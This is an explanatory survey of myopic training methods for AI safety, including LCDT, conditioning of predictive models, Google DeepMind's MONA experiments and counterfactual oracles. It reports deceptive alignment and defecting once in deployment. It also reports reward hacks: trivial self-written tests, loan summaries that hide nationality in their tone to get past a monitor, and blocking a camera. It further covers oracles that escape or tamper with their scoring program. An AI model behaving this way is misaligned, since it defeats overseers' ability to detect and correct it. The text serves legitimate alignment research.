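A myopic imitator might also begin to plan ahead by cooperating with other instances of itself. In the original version of the button game described earlier, pressing the button gives an instance 1 point and takes 10 points from the next instance, so the cooperative choice is not to press it.

An instance that regards its predecessor's choice as settled should press, because pressing adds a point whether or not the instance has already lost 10. But if it reasons superrationally, expecting its predecessor to have made the same choice it makes, pressing scores 1 − 10 = −9 and refraining scores 0.

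The instances don't have to be perfect copies. Let q be the chance that the predecessor made the same choice. Pressing has an expected score of 1 − 10q and refraining has −10(1 − q), so refraining is better whenever q is above 0.55. Each instance gives up a point because it expects the others to do the same, and the chain behaves like one agent with a long horizon.

An instance's uncertainty about its place in the sequence can have the same effect. Suppose the 10-point penalty falls on every instance after the thousandth. An instance that knows it comes early will press, but one that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it comes after the thousandth won't, because the expected penalty is greater than the one point it would gain. Xu and Hubinger compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know what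 position they will occupy. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might likewise behave well in case it is in training, and wait for a better chance to pursue its own goal.

In another of their examples, an instance can take 1 point and end the game, or give up 1 point so that its predecessor gains 10. The instance may have a reason to be generous even though it seems to exist already, because it may be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to create it. In that case, the predecessor might create it only if it is generous. The instance may then defer to earlier versions of itself, although nothing it does can change what they did.

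All of this depends on the model reasoning in these ways, and training may discourage some of that reasoning. One commenter on the post expected policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, to teach reward-seeking models to defect in such dilemmas, because these methods reinforce individual actions. Selection between whole models could instead favour collusion. The prisoner's dilemma experiments fit this prediction, since the REINFORCE learners defected until the researchers added population-based training. The commenter was more worried about a model's uncertainty about where it is, because training may put little or no pressure on that.

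Xu and Hubinger suggested looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent that followed it would defect against its own copies, break any bargain with them, never doubt which instance it was and never pay for its own existence. It would also never turn itself into a different kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory meets most of these conditions but fails the last. Agents that can cooperate with their copies do better on many problems, so an agent that follows causal decision theory has a reason to turn itself into one.

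### A decision theory that ignores its influence on others

Later in 2021, Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed a more specific rule, lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. An LCDT agent starts with a causal diagram of its situation that marks every agent's decisions. It cuts the last link in each path from its present choice to another agent's decision or to a later decision of its own. It then assumes that those decisions have fixed probabilities whatever it does, and picks the action with the best result in the edited diagram. The cuts apply only while it is choosing, so it can still learn from experience that people react to what it does.

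One test problem for LCDT involves deliberately bad imitation. Suppose a model has to match a person's choices between two options for five rounds, and it already knows the first four choices. To use invented payoffs, a match earns 1 point in each of the first four rounds and 20 in the fifth. In the fifth round the person chooses at random, unless the model was wrong in all four earlier rounds, in which case the person copies the model. Matching the first four choices earns 4 points, plus an average of 10 in the fifth round, for an expected total of 14. Getting all four wrong guarantees 20. An agent that follows causal decision theory therefore makes the mistakes on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does will affect the person, so it matches the first four choices.

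In another problem, the model passes through a training stage with an overseer and then a deployment stage without one, but it cannot tell which stage it is in. Defecting in training earns 1 point and ends the game. Defecting in deployment earns 4, and never defecting earns nothing. A model that always defects therefore gets 1 point, while one that defects with probability 5/8 at each stage averages about 1.56, because it sometimes reaches deployment before defecting. Under LCDT, the model assumes that the overseer won't react, so it has no reason to wait and always defects. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because developers then see the bad behaviour in training and can correct it.

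The drawback is that an LCDT agent has no reason even to ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking will make no difference. If its score depends on a person's approval, it is indifferent between all its answers. Shimi and Hubinger therefore propose using it to imitate something like HCH, since imitation requires no influence over anyone. Even if the agent it imitates is deceptive, the imitator has no reason to hide how it works out that agent's next move, which might help researchers who look inside it. But if the rule is relaxed so that the agent takes account of influence passing through just one other decision, it goes back to making deliberate mistakes in the matching game.

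Joe Collman argued in comments on the post that the edited diagram can contradict itself. If an LCDT agent burns someone's kite, it must still expect the person to steer the kite left or right with the same probabilities as before. Hubinger accepted the inconsistency because it exists only while the agent is choosing an action, and an imitator has no need to take actions like burning the kite.

Collman also pointed out that the agent ignores harm it causes by affecting people's decisions or its own later decisions. It might delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes its future self will keep answering as usual. Hubinger replied that it would also do this in training, where developers could see and correct it. He wanted LCDT to guarantee only that a model which behaves well in training isn't doing so to deceive them. Collman doubted that developers could get such an agent to behave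 well at all, since it would accept a disaster for other agents for the sake of a tiny gain elsewhere.

Other objections concern influence that the cuts don't cover:

- An agent that predicts which button someone will press can rewire the buttons, which changes what the person's choice does without changing the choice.
- If the agent models a person as a network of nerve cells, and the diagram doesn't mark that network as an agent, LCDT lets it manipulate the person freely.
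- Somebody could run 1,000 simulated copies of the agent and reward them for a particular action. If the agent thinks it is probably one of the copies, it has a reason to take that action. The reward can come from a simple program that doesn't count as an agent, so LCDT cuts nothing.

LCDT shows that an exact rule can remove the incentive to deceive in some simple problems. But the agents in those problems are already marked, and Shimi and Hubinger left open how a trained network would identify agents or come to follow the rule.

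### Predicting the work of a manipulative AI

Even a perfect myopic imitator is dangerous if it imitates the wrong author, and its user may not know which author it is imitating. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for language models. The paper assumes that the model is a pure predictor, meaning that each output is the best prediction it can make. The user conditions the model by supplying text or other evidence and asking what would accompany it.

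Suppose a user asks a model for a complete solution to AI safety, published a year from now. To predict the document, the model has to estimate who would have written it. In 1990, the players of an exceptionally strong chess game were probably human, but by 2022 they were almost certainly machines. In the same way, the better the work a user asks for, the more likely the model is to predict an AI author. If it predicts a malign one, it will write what that AI would publish to manipulate its readers. The model itself has no goal of manipulating anyone, and it can be less intelligent than the AI it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher trying to give exactly the advice that a malign superintelligence would give. It would be unwise to trust that researcher, even though the researcher is only human.

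They saw a harmless version of this in a GPT-3.5 model, which wrote a short article on the future of AI and then added that an AI writer had written it. They caution that the model may have learned to describe itself as an AI when OpenAI trained it further after pretraining.

The user could make a malign AI author less likely by describing a world in which AI authors are rare. The description could specify that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or that safety researchers have survived a nuclear war and gone on working for decades without advanced AI. But the model may assign some probability to a malign AI already existing in secret and being able to fake all of this evidence. No description of the future can reduce the probability of a malign author below the level set by that possibility.

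Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hidden AI that would certainly produce whatever evidence the user specifies. If people would produce the requested document in only 1 of 10,000 worlds without such an AI, the model should put the chance of a malign author at about 91%. If they would produce it in 1 of 10 such worlds, the chance falls to about 1%. Asking for something less remarkable is therefore safer, and Hubinger and colleagues recommend never asking for more than the model is capable of producing.

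Their other proposals have similar limits. Training a model only on old data would give it less evidence of a hidden AI, but also less knowledge. Developers could try to remove all AI-written text from the training data so that the model learns to predict only human authors, but it would be unlikely to learn this if any such text remained. Even if they removed it all, a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. Users could divide a large project into many modest requests and run them in parallel, but if each request independently has a 1% chance of producing a malign author, 100 requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Feeding each answer into the next request doesn't help either, because years of research that appear overnight look like the work of an AI.

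Hubinger and colleagues think that careful conditioning could safely get a predictor to produce work beyond what a typical person would produce, but not beyond what any conceivable group of people could. They also point out that simply asking about the future is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway, because an accurate predictor will predict malign AI if malign AI is likely.

### Why myopic training does not prove a myopic model

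The discussion so far assumes that training produces the intended kind of predictor, but training scores only a model's answers. Suppose two models both correctly give rain a 70% chance. One reports 70% because its goal is to be accurate. The other wants to gain influence after its release, and reports 70% because training would change it if it answered badly. The second model is a deceptively aligned inner optimiser with a long horizon, yet it gets the best possible expected score on a myopic objective.

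For this reason, *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. According to one reply to the post, myopic cognition is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce by rewarding behaviour alone. The reply recommends acting on the model's internal workings instead.

Finding that a model is myopic would not rule out strategic behavior either, because any sequence of actions serves some myopic goal. For instance, a model might care only about doing well at gradient descent and deceive its trainers to achieve that. Xu and Hubinger thought this unlikely in practice, because the goal is more complicated than most training objectives and training probably could not reach it in gradual steps.

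The kind of model that training produces may depend on how simple each model's goal is. Arguments for expecting deception usually assume that the intended goal is complicated. A model whose goal is to satisfy human preferences has to store either the preferences themselves or some way of locating them in its picture of the world. A deceptive model can store a simple goal of its own and work out what its trainers want when it needs to.

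Hubinger and colleagues think that prediction largely removes this advantage. Nearly everything complicated about predicting text is knowledge of the world, which a deceptive model also needs. Given that knowledge, the goal of minimising loss is very simple to specify. Pretraining also doesn't directly reward caring about the future, so a deceptive model would have to acquire a long horizon separately. It would have to understand its own situation too, which improves predictions of ordinary text only slightly. They conclude that prediction poses the easiest problem of this kind they know of.

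They also give arguments on the other side. A predictor must have some idea of what it is predicting, which they call its "camera". One model might predict whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Another might consider every process that could have generated its data, including simulations run by a malign AI, which could then steer its predictions by altering those simulations. The second camera is probably simpler to specify, and ruling it out makes the intended goal more complicated. A deceptive model could avoid that added complexity by working out, case by case, which predictions would gain it the most power. But it would still have to specify its own goal, and nobody knows how to measure the complexity of either goal.

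A model that predicts people must be able to represent long-term plans, and training might turn that ability into a goal of the model's own. Developers would find this hard to detect when they ask the model what people would write in worlds that don't exist, because they have no correct answer to compare with the model's.

The simplicity argument gives some reason to prefer prediction to a more complicated objective. But it is theoretical and can't show that any particular model is myopic. Hubinger and colleagues themselves want researchers to inspect models for signs of long-term goals.

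### Whether fine-tuned models still predict

Their argument applies most directly to pretrained models, but developers usually train assistants further on human feedback. The most hopeful view of this training, which Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis, is that the assistant is still a predictor but now predicts text from a particular kind of helpful writer. They consider this plausible but uncertain. Training might keep the goal-seeking part of the predicted writer and discard the rest of the predictor. It might also favor an agent with a simple goal that works out how to earn rewards, because that agent could be simpler than a detailed description of the right kind of writer.

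One way to keep the assistant close to the original predictor is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those it had after pretraining. If training finds the best trade-off, the new probability of a response x is proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where π₀ is the pretrained probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

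Suppose a pretrained model would flatter a user 20% of the time and answer frankly otherwise, and training gives 1 point for flattery and none for frankness. With β at 1, the trained model flatters about 40% of the time. With β at 0.1, it flatters more than 99.9% of the time, so a weak penalty preserves little of the original behaviour. Even a strong penalty constrains only the probabilities of the model's responses. A deceptive agent could produce the same probabilities during training, so the formula cannot show whether the model is still a predictor.

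## Agents trained one step at a time on human approval

A KL penalty doesn't limit how far ahead reinforcement learning rewards a model for planning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to limit this directly with a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It applies to agents, which take a series of actions, rather than to predictors.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Some hacks need only one action, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Others need several actions, none of which would earn a high reward alone. MONA is meant to prevent these multi-step hacks, even when nobody can recognise them.

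### The training rule

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[Σⱼ>ᵢ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)],

where r is the reward for a step and γ is the discount rate. The sum gives the action credit for every reward that follows it. MONA drops the sum and adds a judgement by an overseer, so the agent maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a written rule or another model. It can take any amount of time to evaluate the action, but the approval must not depend on the action's actual effects.

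Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can choose between two first steps, neither of which earns anything immediately. The first leads to a later reward of 5, and the overseer correctly values it at 5. The second begins a plan that will earn 9, but the overseer sees no point in it and values it at 1. Ordinary training favours the second step by 9 to 5, while MONA favours the first by 5 to 1. The result is the same whether the plan worth 9 is a brilliant discovery or a way of tampering with the reward, so MONA protects against exploits the overseer doesn't understand but also steers the agent away from good plans of that kind.

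### Writing easy tests

In the first of the paper's three environments, a language model solves programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests, and another model scores whether each test is valid and correct. It then writes the code, and its main reward is the fraction of its own tests that the code passes. No score measures how much of the problem the tests cover, so the model can cheat by writing correct but trivial tests and then trivial code.

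Farquhar and colleagues gave both training methods the same feedback. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less reward on their own tests but did better on hidden tests of good quality.

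The reward for writing tests counts for a tenth as much as the reward for passing them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and the model's code would pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring a small penalty for long code, the model earns a total of 0.8 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 either way. This removes the reason to write trivial tests, but the feedback gives the model no reason to write thorough ones. The MONA model's better tests presumably reflect habits it already had.

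The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already so good at such problems that training had little to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the model tried and learned.

### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects the application after reading only the summary. The model is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any summary that refers to it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

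With ordinary training, the model scored close to the maximum of 1 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $355 a year more than she spent, and the summary praised her low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the summary stressed how little money she had left. Changing the nationality on applications sharply lowered the model's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality.

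The MONA models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. They lost more than half of the measured reward but almost none of the performance the designers wanted.

The researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty in one case, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the nationality in the tone. They suspect that it already tended to avoid the subject before this training, so the monitor probably did not cause it to hide its reasoning.

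### Blocking a camera

The third environment is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box delivered, so a camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by first blocking the camera with a box and then delivering both.

An honest delivery that takes 10 moves earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while an exploit that takes 20 earns 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, so ordinary training favours the exploit. For MONA, the approval for each move was calculated as the expected future score under the best honest policy. Blocking the camera only delays an honest delivery, so it earns less approval than pushing a box towards the hole.

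They also trained small neural networks on this task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final results from the data they released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath did not repeat the training runs, so these figures are a check on the published data, not an independent replication.

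Farquhar and colleagues started one set of runs with a network that always cheated, and MONA trained it to stop. They ran this test to rule out the possibility that MONA had succeeded only because its agents never discovered the exploit.

The researchers also varied the horizon in the grid. Agents that optimised over more steps cheated more often. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents with a very short horizon often failed to deliver any box. Even with a lot of noise, though, agents with some intermediate horizon mostly did the job without cheating. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the exploit takes would have trouble finding that horizon.

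Another environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but always went back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so MONA had no lasting exploit to prevent.

### When approval depends on what happens next

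MONA's protection depends on how the overseer determines approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the monitor's rating with a reward based on what a frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, decided after reading the summary. Although the agent still received credit for only one step at a time, it quickly learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone again, and the frozen copy based its decisions on that tone.

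A designer could make the same mistake less obviously by having the overseer ask a prediction market how well each summary will score. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will approve the summary without knowing why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want the approval to reflect whether the overseer can see why a step helps. If the overseer instead waits for the final result and works backwards from it to score each step, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

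Heath tested approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Because the agent rarely delivered even one box, it had little opportunity to cheat by delivering two, so this result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. It suggests that the original agent's near-perfect record depended heavily on an overseer that already knew the solution.

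### Exploits that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that an agent can complete in a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long code, rather than MONA, ultimately removed the benefit of doing this.

The designer decides what counts as one step. If the model had submitted its tests and code together, the trick with the trivial tests would have fitted into one step and earned full credit. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that an overseer can judge each one and none can do serious harm, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

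A single message can also mislead the overseer. The paper proves with a causal diagram that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, but does have an incentive to control its present approval, for example by making a bad action look promising. Letting the agent explain its actions would help an overseer who doesn't understand their purpose, but would also give the agent more opportunity to persuade the overseer. Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies resembles MONA, and it can still teach the chatbot to flatter.

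### Whether approval brings the long horizon back

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against myopic training, saying that an overseer's approval is useful only if the overseer looks far ahead. An overseer who wants an agent to gather berries will approve of whatever seems likely to produce more berries. If acquiring money and influence would help, a far-sighted overseer's approval will teach the agent to acquire them, just as a reward for berries would.

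Ngo also showed that the two kinds of feedback are interchangeable in principle. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. Now define a reward

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′).

If an agent adds up these rewards over a whole episode and acts optimally after the first action, each subtracted term cancels the approval of the next action, leaving only M(s, a) for the first. An agent with a long horizon and reward r therefore prefers the same actions as a myopic agent trained on M.

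Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted the equivalence but thought it missed the practical point that people make mistakes. A small mistake in a reward can make a disastrous plan the best one available. A small mistake in approval is less likely to, because the overseer would have to approve of the plan at every step, and would object on seeing the agent seize power to gather berries. Ngo answered that a series of actions could gradually mislead the overseer until each next step looked good. He added that an overseer who watches how events turn out before rating the earlier steps would again reward such a series.

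MONA forbids overseers to rate steps in that way, and the loan experiment with the frozen copy supports Ngo's warning about it. He is still right that a gradual deception can succeed if the overseer approves each message when the agent sends it, although MONA gives the early messages no extra credit for making the later ones work. Ngo was also right that the long horizon comes back through the overseer, but "non-myopic approval" is meant to bring it back, so that the agent plans ahead in ways the overseer can follow.

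Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks myopically. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge this too in a blog post also called *MONA*, and credit Ngo's essay for much of the point. An agent might think about its own goals and choose a single action that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA doesn't reward it for doing so, but training might still select such an agent because it is good at the task in other ways. The three researchers call this a reasonable concern and offer no guarantee against it.

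### How much capability the method gives up

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, Byrnes (2023) compared the training rule in an earlier version of the proposal to a stop-gradient, because the rule treats the agent's earlier steps as fixed. He agreed that the rule would stop training from gradually reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for power. But he expected it to make a highly capable AI much less useful, and perhaps unable to do anything significant.

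He imagines an agent that is designing an aircraft and proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature used to treat its steel. This might be the right question, but the overseer hasn't done the months of work that led to it. The agent cares only about approval, so the overseer must be able to pick out the one useful email from thousands that look just as sensible. That could require repeating much of the project.

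Byrnes thinks the agent would be especially bad at finding out what it doesn't know. If it says it is unsure about a safety standard and wants to buy a copy, the overseer can't tell whether it is really unsure, so training rewards requests that look informative to the overseer, whether or not the agent learns anything from them.

Some good actions make no sense to any human overseer at the time. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. They intend the method for much more capable systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

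The MONA paper also proves that the loss in performance need not be large in principle. If the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would earn after it, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it picks the best action at every step and the expert may not. But the proof assumes that the overseer can accurately value every action, and in Byrnes's aircraft example the overseer can't.

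In the comments on the blog post, Byrnes asked whether MONA was the idea he had criticised. Shah confirmed that it was, but did not respond to Byrnes's doubts about capability. Another commenter feared that agents would learn to take actions that looked good and achieved nothing. Shah replied that an overseer might carelessly approve of clicking on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, but would then see the menu and approve of going back. He expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless, and took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

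The experiments partly answer Byrnes. In both language tasks, MONA improved the agent's performance on what the designers really wanted, with a reviewer based on the same model as the agent. But each task had only two steps, and the second step's reward came from running the code or checking the loan decision. Neither task resembles a long project in which the agent knows far more than its overseer. Byrnes also warned that his argument assumes AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does, and might not apply to language models. It is therefore still unknown how much MONA would reduce an agent's performance on long tasks.

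### What this means for predictors

Like the hospital predictor's bad forecast on Monday, the trivial tests increase reward only through a later step. Given identical feedback, language models learned to write such tests only when later rewards counted towards the first step. This supports the conclusion Krueger and colleagues drew from much smaller learners, that whether a learner makes this kind of sacrifice depends on how training assigns credit.

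Approval matters less for a predictor than for an agent. Without approval, a myopic agent may never learn the early steps of a long task. A predictor finishes its task with each answer, so it loses little by ignoring later scores, and most of Byrnes's objections don't apply to predictors.

The bank-run forecaster also looks only one step ahead, but its score depends on what its forecast causes, while MONA requires approval that doesn't depend on an action's effects. The loan experiment with the frozen copy comes closest to the forecaster's situation. A model wrote one message, a reader acted on it, and the model's score depended on what the reader did. The model learned to steer the reader even though training credited only that one step. The experiment doesn't show that a forecaster would learn to cause a bank run, because the reader was another language model and the score rewarded correct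 loan decisions.

A designer could instead have an overseer judge each forecast before the event, so that the forecaster would get no reward for causing a bank run. But the forecaster would then learn to make forecasts that the overseer finds convincing, and its training would no longer use the actual outcomes.

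## Forecasts scored only when nobody has read them

A designer can train a forecaster on real outcomes without rewarding it for causing them, by scoring only the forecasts that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system trained this way a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, would get the most reward by escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade its users to release it.

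### How the oracle earns its score

The procedure has four steps:

1. A user asks about something that an automated system can check later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. A random draw erases a small share of answers. Nobody ever reads these, but the automated system keeps a private copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
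4. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

Let U be the event that the answer goes unread, o the answer, F the outcome and S the scoring rule. The expected reward is

P(U) × E[S(F, o) | U] + (1 − P(U)) × 0.

A random draw decides whether U happens, so the answer cannot change P(U). When U happens, nobody sees the answer, so it cannot change F either. The scoring rule's guarantee of honesty therefore holds whenever the answer is scored, and the best answer is the probability of F given U, regardless of how the answer would affect its readers.

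Suppose a town's oracle forecasts whether petrol will run short this weekend, and the draw erases 2% of its answers. The chance of a shortage is 20% if nobody reads a forecast, but drivers who read one fill their tanks early, which makes a shortage more likely. The table uses invented probabilities and the quadratic score.

| Forecast | Chance of shortage if unread | Chance if read | Expected score if unread | Expected score if read |
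| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 20% | 95% | −0.30 | 0.90 |

A forecaster scored on what happens after people read its answer would announce 90% rather than 20% and almost certainly cause a shortage. The counterfactual oracle's expected reward is 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.0136 for a forecast of 20% and −0.006 for 90%, so it announces 20%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on forecasts people read. This shows that the oracle learns to predict what a company would earn if nobody read the forecast. It doesn't test whether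 the design restrains a system that could manipulate people, because the network had no information about investors.

### Why later scores must not count

The design works only if the oracle is myopic. Suppose a slightly worse answer on Monday loses 0.05 points if the draw erases it, but makes Tuesday's question 0.2 points easier if people read it. With a 2% chance of erasure each day, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 points, and the expected gain is 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.004. An oracle that maximizes its total score therefore gives the worse answer, even though it is scored only on answers nobody reads. Making erasures rarer doesn't help, because it shrinks the loss as well as the gain.

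An oracle that is shut down after each answer still has an incentive to escape if its goals include its successors' scores. In the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter pointed out that a nearly identical oracle will soon be asked a similar question. Others replied that the designer can reward the oracle for the current question alone, but added that it must also not treat its successors' choices as linked to its own.

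Some uses of the oracle give it a stronger incentive to manipulate. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong announced a competition for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle. In Hubinger's entry, a person answers the question after the oracle's answer is erased, using the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle is scored on how well it predicted the person's answer. Another participant worried that the oracle might shape its help to make the person's final answer easier to predict. The reply was that an oracle has no reason to do this if it answers each question only to maximize its score on that question.

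The 2017 paper's other design also needs myopia. It limits the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider harmless, but an oracle that plans across questions could combine several of them into a dangerous message. The short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts either, since a "yes" might be enough to start a bank run.

### A forecast for people who were never warned

A more practical objection is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, so the forecast can be wrong for the people who do read it. In the petrol example, they see a forecast of 20% when the chance of a shortage has already risen to 30%. Armstrong himself warned in *Contest* that an answer might not mean anything real to its readers.

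Scoring forecasts only when nobody has read them is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions that defeat themselves. Suppose the chance of an epidemic is 80% if nobody reads a forecast and 10% if health officials read one of 80%. An ordinary forecaster that announced 80% would have an expected quadratic score of −0.16, so it would have an incentive to withhold or change the forecast. The counterfactual oracle is not penalized for giving the warning. The Ebola projection of 2014 was a warning of this kind.

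The objection is stronger when users need to know what will happen now that they have read the forecast. A hospital manager who changed the staff rota in response to a forecast wants another forecast for the new rota. The manager can ask a second oracle once the first has finished, and the second oracle's answer will describe a world in which people have read the first forecast but not the second. Reading the second forecast may change the outcome again.

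The drawback matters least when users want work done rather than a forecast. A good proof, for example, is just as useful to someone who lives in a different world from its predicted author. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, Armstrong judged the best suggestions to be those that had the oracle predict what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. Dai's entry asks for the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum.

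But somebody still has to do the work whenever the draw erases an answer, because otherwise the oracle has nothing to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors actually test it when the answer is erased.

### Learning from rare erasures

An oracle that answers ten questions a day with an erasure rate of 2% gets about 73 scores a year. Its designer could erase more answers, but each erasure leaves a user without a forecast.

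The zero rewards could also mislead the oracle. If the score is the negative of the squared error, the best possible score is 0, which is also the reward for every answer that people read. A learner that averaged its rewards for each answer would rate a bad answer as perfect if the draw had never erased it. The replies in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* suggest skipping the training update whenever people read the answer, and training the oracle thoroughly before its release. Old records suit this early training because their outcomes happened before the oracle could influence anything.

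With these changes the design looks much like online supervised learning. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that erasing an answer amounts to choosing that question as a training example. He quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, on the benefit of choosing at random after the system has answered. The scored questions are then a fair sample of all the questions, so a system that does well on them should do well on the rest. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* contrasts this with ordinary training data, which go out of date and contain patterns that don't carry over to new cases.

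A fair sample can still miss rare failures. If one question in 1,000 leads to a disastrous answer, this oracle will give about four such answers a year, and the draw will erase one about every 14 years.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle that needs no real erasures. The oracle works out the best answer in an internal model where nobody reads the answer, so users always get their forecast. Without erasures, it never observes such a world directly, so it depends on having a good model of one.

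### Other forecasts in the unread world

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't help much if people read the same forecast somewhere else. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users from asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise the first oracle would predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

A ban is easy within one company but difficult across a market. Suppose two newspapers each run an oracle and independently erase 2% of its answers. When one paper erases its forecast, people can still read the other's 98% of the time, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the other helped to cause. If depositors react to either paper's forecast as in the bank-run example, and both oracles start at 70%, each will be scored against a true figure of nearly 72%. Both forecasts will drift up towards 90%, although neither oracle is rewarded for its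 own influence.

A commenter on Dai's post suggested that all the oracles share one random draw, so that their answers are all withheld at the same time. Each oracle would then be scored in a world where nobody had read any of the forecasts, but competitors would have to agree to the arrangement. A human forecaster whom everybody believes would cause less trouble than another oracle, because the oracle could treat that person's forecast as part of the world and would have no influence over it.

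The world in which nobody reads the forecast might also contain a hostile AI. An oracle could then pass on a text that the AI would write to manipulate its readers, as could a language model asked for a document from the future. A participant in the competition noted that such messages could travel back through a chain of oracles, each predicting the next one's answer. The participant later suggested that people use no oracles for N days after erasing a forecast about those N days. This breaks the chain, but a single oracle could still pass on a message from within its own forecasting period.

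### Changing the label instead of the forecast

The argument so far assumes that the scoring system compares the answer with what really happened. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Dai's post that a physical machine calculates the loss and the oracle might be able to affect it. He added in another discussion that people could not check for tampering in the erased cases, since the design forbids them to look.

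Dai first replied that the designer could keep the answer in protected memory, produce the correct label independently and compare the two with a very simple program. Christiano argued that gradient descent would not reward hacking the program in any case, so the danger would come from an inner optimiser. Dai then distinguished three goals that such an optimiser might have:

- It might try to match the label by improving its answer.
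- It might try to lower the number that the scoring program calculates, and hack the program if it could.
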